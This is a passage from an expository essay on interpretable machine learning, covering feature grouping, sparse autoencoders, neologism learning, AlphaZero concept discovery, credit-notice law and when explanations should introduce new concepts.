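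An intervention can test this. If we turn off the Texas features and turn on the California ones, the structured version predicts "Sacramento", while the unfolded rule still predicts "Austin" because the prompt hasn't changed. The result can therefore favour one version over the other, whereas no experiment on the model could favour one grouping of conditions over another in the 2019 rules. This holds only if the method for finding the features isn't so flexible that it could find "Texas" in any network.

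### Grouping features into larger nodes

A graph usually has several features for a concept such as Texas, and researchers group them into a "supernode" with one label. This resembles folding, since one name replaces several items, but folding preserves every prediction, while grouping features can hide some of their effects. Suppose one Texas feature raises the score for "Austin" by 3 and another lowers it by 2. The supernode's total effect is +1, and a reader who sees only the merged graph will not know that the two features have opposite effects. Keeping the list of members avoids this loss, but the reader then has to look at the larger graph again.

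People usually group features by what their labels have in common. This is close to Ross King's wish that the terms in a group be related, but grouping by hand takes a lot of time. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives the descriptions to a language model and lets it form the groups. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals like the Dallas one, and its groups were as interpretable as those made by people, according to automatic measures. These prompts are an easy test, because anyone who knows some geography can tell beforehand that the intermediate step should be a state, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a step nobody expected.

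The grouping also depends on the labels being right. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a method that relies more on behaviour. It runs additional prompts, records when each feature is active, and uses these patterns to group the features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have also jointly published replications and extensions of work on attribution graphs.

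### Measuring what the features leave out

Unlike folding a logical rule, replacing part of a network with discovered features changes the computation, and the size of that change has to be measured.

Even a small reconstruction error can change the model's output if it lies in an important direction. For example, the activations (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) differ by only 2% of their length, but a later layer that depends on the sign of the second number will treat them as opposites. A better test than the size of the error is to run the rest of the model on the reconstructed activations and count how often it gives the same output, as in the definition of fidelity.

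This test is informative only if the error nodes are removed from the model during the run. An error node is defined as the true value minus the rebuilt one, so adding it back restores the original activations exactly and the output has to match. A logical explanation would have the same problem if it included a rule ending with "and whatever else is needed". For a single graph, researchers can instead report how much of the influence on the output comes through features and how much through error nodes. If most of it comes through error nodes, the graph explains little, however well its features are labelled.

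### Known and unknown concepts

Researchers disagree about what these features are good for. Several studies have found that sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. In *Position* (2025), Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues accept these results but argue that they all concern known concepts, which a person chooses beforehand and wants to detect or use to change the model's behaviour. They recommend sparse autoencoders for tasks where the researcher hopes to discover the concept, such as an unsuspected bias in a model or an unknown predictor of patients' health.

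The loss functions may explain this distinction. A probe learns from labelled examples of a concept, while a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations using few active features. In the example with animals and dogs, a probe for "animal" can find every animal passage. If a fifth of those passages are about dogs, the autoencoder's "animal" feature will miss that fifth. But because a probe needs labelled examples, it can only be trained to find concepts that someone has already thought of.

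Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper is more favourable to acting on known concepts. He regards changing a model's behaviour through a feature for a single concept as a case of benign leakage, and cites studies in which this produced targeted changes. These studies show that such features can work, but simpler methods may still work better.

The argument of Peng and colleagues also needs the condition that promising features are tested on new data, because discovery produces false leads. If a researcher tests 10,000 features for links with patients' health at a 5% significance level, she can expect to find about 500 links even if none of the features matters. Once a feature has passed a test on new data, it matters little that another training run would have missed it. This instability is more serious for claims that a model lacks some concept, since a different run might have found it.

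### Discovering first and naming afterwards

Some methods combine discovered features with a concept bottleneck. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) works with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as lists of numbers in the same space, so that a picture of a dog lies close to the word "dog". The method has three stages:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of a large set of unlabelled images.
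2. Name each feature by comparing its direction with CLIP's representations of the words in a large vocabulary.
3. Train a classifier that uses only the named features.

This avoids the expense of labelling every training image with concepts, which Koh and colleagues consider a drawback of their own method. The same features can also serve several tasks, because the first two stages don't depend on what the classifier will predict.

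These features are invented if we fix the background vocabulary before the first stage, and predefined if we fix it before the third. In the second case, an explanation of the classifier's prediction that mentions only these features is unstructured. But we can't infer much from that about how well a reader will understand the explanation, because a program names the features and the names may be wrong.

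Leakage can also return, because the classifier receives a feature's strength rather than its name, and two images that both deserve the label "striped" can have different strengths for reasons unrelated to stripes. The naming step can also mislabel features. Some word in the vocabulary is always the closest to a feature, so a feature that no word describes will still get a name unless the method sets a minimum similarity.

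## Concepts for which people have no word

A naming method that picks the closest word assumes that some word is close enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think this assumption is often false. Their argument has three premises:

1. Models draw distinctions that people do not.
2. Existing words blur these distinctions.
3. People can understand and control a model only if they can refer to its distinctions concisely.

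They conclude that people need new words, but they treat the faithfulness of explanations as a separate problem that their proposal leaves unsolved. In their view, a new word succeeds if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as an instruction that the model follows.

### Whether models have concepts of their own

The usual example for the first premise is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised the best human players, and Hewitt and colleagues write that nobody yet understands the general idea behind it.

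One objection is that better models will come to share our concepts. The chess program AlphaZero offers some support. It learned only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its activations. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between machine and human concepts will widen again once machines outperform people. The chess result doesn't contradict them, since a program can have all our concepts and others as well.

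A better objection is that superhuman play does not require new concepts. A program may calculate further ahead or combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. We can't tell from a single brilliant move whether the program did one of these or used a new concept, so the first premise needs evidence from inside a model.

### Whether the old words are enough

For the second premise, Hewitt and colleagues mention a unit in a language model that OpenAI researchers called the "sentiment neuron", because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They would call the concept "sentiment" with a subscript *M* for "machine", to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment. But the subscript doesn't show how the two differ. If the unit turned out to ignore sarcasm, the phrase "sentiment, ignoring sarcasm" would be more informative than a single new word, and it uses only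 existing words.

One reply is that we can always describe such a concept at length in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but they answer that long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house at every mention, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

With this concession, the third premise becomes a claim about length and reuse, much like the case for keeping "specific gravity". It is a good reason to coin a word that will recur in many explanations but, as the break-even formula showed, no reason to coin one that will be used once in a single explanation. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its argument supports.

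The concession may also be too generous, because a description can exist that no one can understand. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) treats a new word in a language model as a weighted combination of the words the model already has. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and they typically have far more words than each list has numbers. Some combination will therefore nearly always fit, but a sum over thousands of weighted words doesn't explain the new word to a person.

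### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so for each position the researchers could compare the line it chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights *v*, as many of them zero as possible, such that

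$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{at every step } t$$

where *z*⁺ contains a layer's activations along the chosen line and *z*⁻ those along a worse one. The concept is whatever *v* measures, and the chosen line has more of it throughout. (A list of zeros satisfies the inequality as written, so the calculation has to demand some minimum difference.) For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.

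Finding such weights for one position proves very little. The layers Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 units each, and with far fewer comparisons than weights, a suitable *v* will nearly always exist. They therefore looked for evidence in other positions, collecting "prototypes" in which the same weights also separate the chosen line from a worse one.

They filtered the concepts in two ways:

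- **Teachability.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. It trained on some prototypes and took a test on others. As a control, the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these learned the concept more slowly. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
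- **Novelty.** The researchers ran the network on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if patterns of activation from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed a further 27.1% of what remained.

Of every 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would survive both filters.

The novelty filter compares games, not what players know, so an idea may pass as new even if grandmasters know it well but rarely get a position in which to play it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept they count as new may be closely related to familiar ones, with the novelty lying in where AlphaZero applies it.

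### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first attempted about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
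|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But for any gains and losses that fit these counts and this average, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be significant with a standard error of 0.32, but a cruder test is less encouraging. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, the ten that changed would split eight to two, or more unevenly, about 11% of the time. The researchers themselves call the study a proof of concept.

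The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the small sample. All four grandmasters studied solutions for the concepts they were later tested on, so we can't tell from the scores whether they learned the concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style. Someone who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may start looking for strange moves everywhere. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and think such experienced players are less prone to it. However, their artificial students also got better at random positions after training on a concept, which suggests that students also learn something general from the prototypes. A few final puzzles on concepts the grandmaster had not studied would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

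The grandmasters also never saw a name or a definition for any concept. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black can chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to move it in the first place. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

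Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, a description that would fit much good chess. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Many definitions fit so few examples, and nobody knows whether the grandmaster arrived at the same one as AlphaZero. If the improvement is real, it also counts against the third premise, because the grandmasters learned something from the machine without a new word for it.

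### Teaching a language model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by giving a language model a new word and training the model's representation of it. They call the method neologism learning. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by an embedding. The method

1. adds a token that does not occur in any existing text;
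2. puts it into ordinary requests, such as a question followed by "Give me a … answer", with the new token in the gap;
3. pairs each request with an answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't;
4. adjusts the new token's embedding, and nothing else, to make the first kind of answer more likely.

The model behaves exactly as before whenever the new token is absent. This is an advantage over retraining when the goal is to explain the model, because the model under study stays the same.

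Most concepts in these experiments were human ones. The position paper has one exception, a word for answers that the model Gemma itself rates as good. Answers requested as "extremely good" in this sense got an average score of 3.8 from Gemma, against 3.2 for those requested as "extremely not good". The gap is small, though Gemma gives most answers a 4. The training data never used the word with "not".

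Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a later, small version of Gemma. For each of seven simple concepts, they trained a token on 2,100 examples. The first column of numbers below shows how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers each token closed.

| Concept | New token | Long description | First synonym |
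|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

### Asking the model what the word means

The other two columns come from asking Gemma to explain the new word. The researchers asked it for synonyms and put twelve open questions to it, such as what characterises answers of this kind. A stronger model, Gemini, then condensed the replies into one long description. In what they call plug-in evaluation, the researchers checked a synonym or description by putting it into the request in place of the new token and measuring the effect on Gemma's answers.

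On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the tokens, which favours the view that existing words are enough. The exception was the overuse of "like", where the description closed only 32% of the gap. But all seven concepts have ordinary English descriptions, so they are a weak test of the claim that some concepts have none.

It is also unclear how far the descriptions reflect Gemma's own account of the word. Its replies to the questionnaire contained the new token, so they could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Gemini might write "answer briefly" because the replies were short, even if none of them mentioned length. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

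Plug-in evaluation has the same weakness as fidelity, since two different descriptions can produce the same score. The description for wrong answers includes instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, but gibberish and plausible errors both get the maximum score for wrongness.

A description can even pass the test without meaning anything to people. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, one suggestion was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a Gemini model's from a median of 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" would fail the test for names described earlier, because people don't connect it with brevity.

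The closest thing to a nameless concept in these experiments was "likely", which describes an answer that a Gemini model gives a higher probability than it gives a reference answer. The definition is exact, but nobody could apply it by reading the answers. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the trained token, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the token was trained on many more examples. For short answers, the five examples did better than the token (92% against 74%).

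### Later work on learned words

Researchers have since varied how a model learns the new word. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains the word's embedding on texts that define the concept, again leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model learns an embedding that makes the surrounding text easier to predict. Unlike a reader given an explicit definition, it never substitutes the definition for the word. For the concept of hallucination, where a model makes things up, training went through the texts 200 times in pieces and 200 times as one long document, to help the embedding combine the definitions.

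In the original method, the model can read the new word but cannot write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) removes this restriction by also training the numbers that determine when the model produces the token, and it uses several kinds of question about a trait instead of one kind of request. The token is meant to control later training. It serves as the model's instructions during that training, and the researchers remove it before people use the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) has a similar aim. One of its tokens contains the word "quarantine", and the instructions for generating its training documents forbid that word everywhere else, presumably to keep the token's meaning separate from the word's ordinary meaning.

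*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites neologism learning as evidence that language models can handle new words both as concepts and as symbols. That seems fair, but it doesn't show whether people can learn the same words, and the grandmasters' scores are the only evidence from humans in these experiments.

### Using a learned concept to explain one prediction

Suppose AlphaZero moves its bishop, and someone explains that the move leads to more of concept *v* than the alternatives do. This is true by construction in the position from which the researchers extracted *v*, so we learn almost nothing from the explanation there. In a new position it could be false, which makes it worth checking. We could measure the explanation's fidelity in similar positions and test whether AlphaZero changes its move when we suppress *v* in its activations. The grandmasters' scores aren't evidence on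 either point, because a player can learn to find a move without knowing why the program chose it.

Another limitation is that a trained token shows only that the model can produce one-sentence answers on request. If the model gives a one-sentence answer to an ordinary question, the cause may be something else, such as the question being easy. To explain that answer through the token's concept, we would need to detect the concept in a run without the token, for example with a probe.

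Even a correct explanation that uses a new concept should be compared with a longer one in familiar words. Researchers could teach the concept to one group of readers, give another group the best available description in familiar words, and ask both to predict what the model does in a single new case. The first group's effort should include the time spent learning the concept, which for one prediction could easily exceed the time saved by the shorter explanation.

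## Criteria for choosing the form of an explanation

Whether an explanation should use a new concept depends on more than how long the concept takes to learn. Researchers have published guidance on many of the other factors, but it mostly lists what could matter and leaves the choice to whoever writes the explanation.

### Existing guidance

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use "cognitive chunks" for the basic units of an explanation. They suspect that several properties of these units affect how well an explanation works:

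- their form, which may be raw features, derived features that mean something to an expert (such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases), or prototypes;
- their number, although one prototype can contain far more information than one feature;
- their composition, since an explanation may define a new unit from raw ones and then use it, which makes it a structured explanation in all but name.

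The choice depends on the task too. A doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist may have hours to study one. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that experts may prefer a larger explanation to a smaller, more opaque one if the larger one confirms facts they know.

All of these are hypotheses, and Doshi-Velez and Kim don't predict whether defining a new unit will help or hinder a reader. They propose finding out by building a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and entries recording how well people did. Filling it in would be expensive, because every entry needs an experiment in a real application.

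Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, draw on five projects of their own, in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring. They found that developers usually want the features the model uses, while people who make decisions with a model, or are affected by them, need features that relate to the real world. The properties they distinguish include these:

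| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Readable | No codes that the reader doesn't know, so "age" rather than "x12" |
| Understandable | Something real that the reader can reason about, unlike the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | A reason to believe that the feature is related to the prediction |
| Trackable | A clear link to the raw data behind the value |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recalculate the value from the raw data |

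A feature can have some of these properties and still confuse people. In the child-welfare project, a social worker saw that missing birth dates for both parents had lowered a child's predicted risk. She understood the feature, but she could not imagine why missing dates would be protective and so had no reason to think the feature relevant.

Zytek and colleagues recommend "abstract concepts" designed by experts, such as "participation", which combines hours of video watched and homework attempted. Such concepts are invented features if the background vocabulary contains only the raw measurements. They expect these concepts to be much easier to take in than many separate features, but they did not measure this. Only one of the 106 papers they reviewed had measured the interpretability of features with users, by giving 35 people each feature's formula and asking them to calculate the feature's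 value for new data.

One of their examples is a feature called "quality" in a model that predicts a car's top speed. They classify it as readable, understandable and meaningful, but neither trackable nor simulatable, so a reader could follow it easily but couldn't check it. They don't settle which of these properties should take priority, and they leave a more formal connection between users' needs and features to future work.

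*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) requires each concept to have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user. It also says that the output should stay the same if the concepts do. For example, if a model classifies an object as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture should not change the classification. A concept bottleneck with leakage would fail this test.

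Rossberg et al. (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, select a model's features partly by how understandable people rate them. This method helps in choosing among predefined features but not in deciding whether to invent one. One of their sample explanations is that a customer will stay with a company because "their streaming movies category is No internet service", so understandable features don't guarantee natural wording. Rossberg et al. say they still need user feedback to assess the real effect.

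Designers can also fit the vocabulary to the audience. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) suggests accessible concepts for schools and specialist ones for tasks like diagnosing skin cancer, but warns that with 250 or more concepts, computing every explanation can take prohibitively long. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that teaches non-experts how language models work, shows a model's activations as ranked lists of words or word parts and avoids most technical terms. Its users complained about jargon far less often than people whose tutorial used terms like "attention heads". The comparison of what the two groups learned was inconclusive.

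### Six questions about a new feature

This guidance and the experiments in earlier sections suggest six questions to ask before introducing a feature.

1. Is the unstructured explanation already short? A reader can take in two or three conditions directly, and a new name is one more thing to remember.
2. Will the feature recur? A name for three conditions shortens the text only from its third use onwards, and the uses have to be ones that the same reader will see.
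3. Does the reader know the term, or have time to learn it? A familiar term can save effort immediately, whereas unfamiliar names made people slower in the alien experiments.
4. Can the reader see the definition and check it? If not, a misleading name or an empty definition may go unnoticed. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, describes a useful standard: people should be able to predict which concepts are active from the input, and then the output from the active concepts.
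5. Does the feature reappear when the method is rerun? If it depends on the random start of a training run, it is weaker evidence about the model. A feature made by folding has a fixed definition, so this question matters there only if the search for the rule involved chance, as it does with LIME's random copies.
6. Did anyone measure fidelity after introducing the feature? Folding conditions joined by "and" can't change fidelity, but most other ways of making a feature can.

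Zytek and colleagues' data on patches of forest show how a feature that looks sensible can reduce fidelity. Three predefined features measure the light on a patch at different times of day, and a new one, "light level", summarises their total.

| Patch | 9 a.m. | Noon | 3 p.m. | Total | Light level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 231 | 211 | 598 | High |
| 2 | 228 | 229 | 187 | 644 | High |
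| 3 | 210 | 131 | 103 | 444 | Medium |

Suppose a model predicts pine trees wherever the 3 p.m. value is above 200, which is true only of the first patch. The rule "pine if the light level is high" is then wrong about the second patch, and fidelity falls from 1.0 to 0.67. Raising the cutoff for "high" wouldn't help, because the second patch has a larger total than the first. Readers also couldn't check the label, because the description gives the total but not the cutoff between "medium" and "high".

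The six answers should not carry equal weight. Low fidelity or an uncheckable definition should normally rule a feature out, because brevity doesn't justify an explanation that misdescribes the model or that nobody can check. Length, recurrence and familiarity can be traded against each other, and the right balance depends on the reader. When the structured and unstructured versions are about equal on these three criteria, the unstructured one seems the safer default because it doesn't require readers to remember definitions or interpret names correctly.

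### Legal duties

The law sometimes limits how an explanation can be worded. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender that refuses consumer credit to either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The statement must include the principal reasons, and it can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

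The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several points about wording:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its relevance is unclear to the applicant ("age of automobile" is the example).
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.
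- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

A notice can therefore comply while explaining little. The reason "length of residence" doesn't specify how long would have been enough, so it can't be used to predict outcomes for other applicants, and its fidelity can't be calculated.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that the duty to give specific reasons applies equally to decisions based on complex models. In a note, it added that lenders who explain a model through an approximation must be able to validate the approximation's accuracy, which comes close to requiring them to measure fidelity. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the reasons listed in the sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate or not specific.

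The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, including the 2022 circular. Its website now shows the 2023 circular only as archived. In the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB does not dispute the content of the withdrawn documents, and it may reinstate some of them. Withdrawing guidance doesn't amend a regulation, so lenders who use complex models still have to give specific reasons under Regulation B.

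Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a different right. If a decision significantly and adversely affects someone, the person or organisation using the AI system must, on request, give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes systems that assess whether people are creditworthy.

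It is not entirely clear when this right begins to apply. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide to the article, gives the original date as 2 August 2026. DLA Piper reports that the Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, has since postponed many duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the August date still holds for provisions the Omnibus did not postpone. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the delay in the original proposal as applying to Chapter III of the Act, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

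Article 86 has therefore probably applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. This is an inference from the structure of the Act, and a court might decide otherwise.

### A refused loan

None of these legal texts mentions invented features, so how they apply to such features is also a matter of inference. The American commentary limits the reasons to factors that the lender scored. A feature that first appears in the explanation was not scored, so it is hard to defend as a reason even if the explanation has perfect fidelity. A concept that the model itself computes, as in a concept bottleneck, is easier to defend, but it could still be too vague to count as specific. Article 86 doesn't limit the wording to scored factors in the same way, but an unfamiliar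 name would be unclear to most applicants.

Grouping can even change which reason comes first. One method that the CFPB commentary accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose a lender adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Average of those who just passed | Applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 40 | 28 | 12 |
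| Length of residence | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Age of oldest account | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| Missed payments | 35 | 32 | 3 |

A notice with four reasons would list the first four factors, starting with debt. If the lender groups the last three under "credit history", the group has a shortfall of 16 and becomes the main reason. The notice is shorter and covers every factor, but the applicant may well conclude that missed payments were the problem, although she lost the fewest points for them.

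A vague group of features can also hide a model's bias. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a higher risk of reoffending for black people, and a developer who conceals this by including race in a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors".

The only argument for the group is that "credit history" is a more familiar term than "age of oldest account". Specificity should matter more than familiarity here because, according to the 2022 circular, the notice is meant to help applicants improve their credit status or correct a lender's mistake, and for that they need to know which factor to look at. Everything else also favours the unstructured form. The list is short, the applicant will probably read only one such letter, and she has no reason to learn the lender's terms.

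### Hundreds of toxicity predictions

A chemist who reviews hundreds of predictions has more to gain from new terms. Suppose a model classifies 300 molecules as toxic, the explanation of each prediction has five conditions, and 40 of the explanations share the same three. If those three conditions have a name, the chemist can collect the 40 molecules and judge the shared pattern once. This is a better reason to name them than shortening the rules, since the name saves only 76 of the 1,800 literals, or 4%.

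The criteria conflict when the group that recurs most often makes no chemical sense. A program that looks for the shortest text may combine an atom's charge with an unrelated test result. Counting uses is a good way to find candidates, but the chemist should decide which to keep. For each group with, say, ten or more uses, the program could show the definition and a few molecules with and without the feature, and let the chemist name, split or reject it. Checking a second batch of molecules would show whether the group recurs there too.

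If deciding on each candidate term takes three minutes, 20 candidates take an hour. An hour is reasonable for explaining 300 predictions but too long for ten. Accepted terms become part of the background vocabulary, and rules that have nothing in common with the others can stay as they are.

This case rests on reasoning rather than on an experiment with chemists. Experts also don't always want summaries. Security analysts who worked with Zytek and colleagues found raw network logs more useful than features calculated from them, because they had to look up the specific internet addresses a suspect computer had contacted. A chemist may likewise want to see the molecule before any list of its features.

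### Unknown behaviour in a language model

An auditor looking for unknown behaviour can't rely on a fixed vocabulary, since the behaviour may depend on something nobody thought to include. Suppose the auditor has a list of properties to test, such as a user's sex or nationality, but the model gives shorter answers to people who make spelling mistakes. An unstructured explanation would miss this if spelling isn't on the list. A sparse autoencoder might find a feature that is active on misspelled prompts.

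Such a feature initially does poorly on several of the six questions. It has no name, its exact definition is too long to read, and another training run may not find it. Rejecting it for these reasons would make the search pointless, so the auditor can treat it as a lead at first and apply the strict criteria to what goes into the report.

*ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring the features of sparse autoencoders, illustrates why a promising feature needs testing before it is labeled. Someone looking for features about superheroes found a promising one close to the group they were examining. Further tests showed that it was active for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not for traditional heroes such as Hercules. Calling it a "hero" feature would have wrongly included traditional heroes and left out the entertainment franchises.

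In the spelling example, the auditor needs an invented feature to find the behaviour, but could then test it by sending the model the same prompts with and without mistakes and comparing the length of the answers. If the difference is consistent, the report can state that the model gives shorter answers to misspelled prompts, without mentioning the feature. This statement uses only familiar terms, anyone with access to the model can check it, and it remains true even if the feature never appears again.

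The auditor has to keep the feature in the report if they also want to claim that the model uses it internally. In that case, the feature should reappear in other runs, and turning it off should remove the difference in length. The auditor also has to keep the feature if no one can describe the behaviour in ordinary words, and should then include examples where the feature is active and similar examples where it is not.

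### Showing both forms

A layered explanation lets each reader choose the form. The reader first sees a structured summary and can unfold any feature to see its definition. For the train rule, the summary would be "eastbound because *A* and *B*", with descriptive names in place of the letters, and selecting *A* would reveal "has a short car and a closed car". Unless the features come from folding, someone has to measure the fidelity of each layer.

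Layering changes the calculation of length, because a reader spends no time on a definition that stays closed. Suppose a rule has *n* conditions in *g* groups, and a reader opens definitions containing a share *p* of the conditions. She reads *g* + *pn* conditions instead of *n*, which is less if

$$p<1-\frac{g}{n}$$

With five conditions in two groups, layering saves reading if the reader opens fewer than 60% of the conditions. With ten conditions in two groups, the limit is 80%. A feature that occurs only once can therefore save reading if its definition is hidden until the reader opens it, but not if the definition is always on the page.

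The drawback is that a reader who doesn't open a definition depends entirely on the name. This is most dangerous when the name is clear but wrong, like "short, closed car" for *A*, because the reader then sees no reason to open the definition. One precaution is to show each definition in full the first time and fold it only afterwards. Someone also has to check the names, and a reader who opens every definition reads more than she would have with the flat rule.

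There is little evidence from users. In the heart-surgery project, Zytek and colleagues worked with six clinicians who averaged 17.5 years of experience. They found that a feature like average heart rate could be more useful with the original recording beside it, and their tool displayed both. But this is the designers' own report, not a comparison between groups of users. The original recording also isn't a definition of the feature. A doctor can see a dangerous spike in the recording that the average hides, and she could learn from a definition which period the average covers. She might need either or both. An experiment could give one group the flat rule, a second the full structured version and a third the layered one, record which definitions people open, and test everyone on new cases.

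Lenders have less freedom to layer their explanations. Regulation B allows a lender to withhold reasons until the applicant asks for them, but it doesn't provide for giving a vague reason first and a specific one only on request. The safer reading is that any reasons in the first notice should be the factors the lender scored, with any summary after them.
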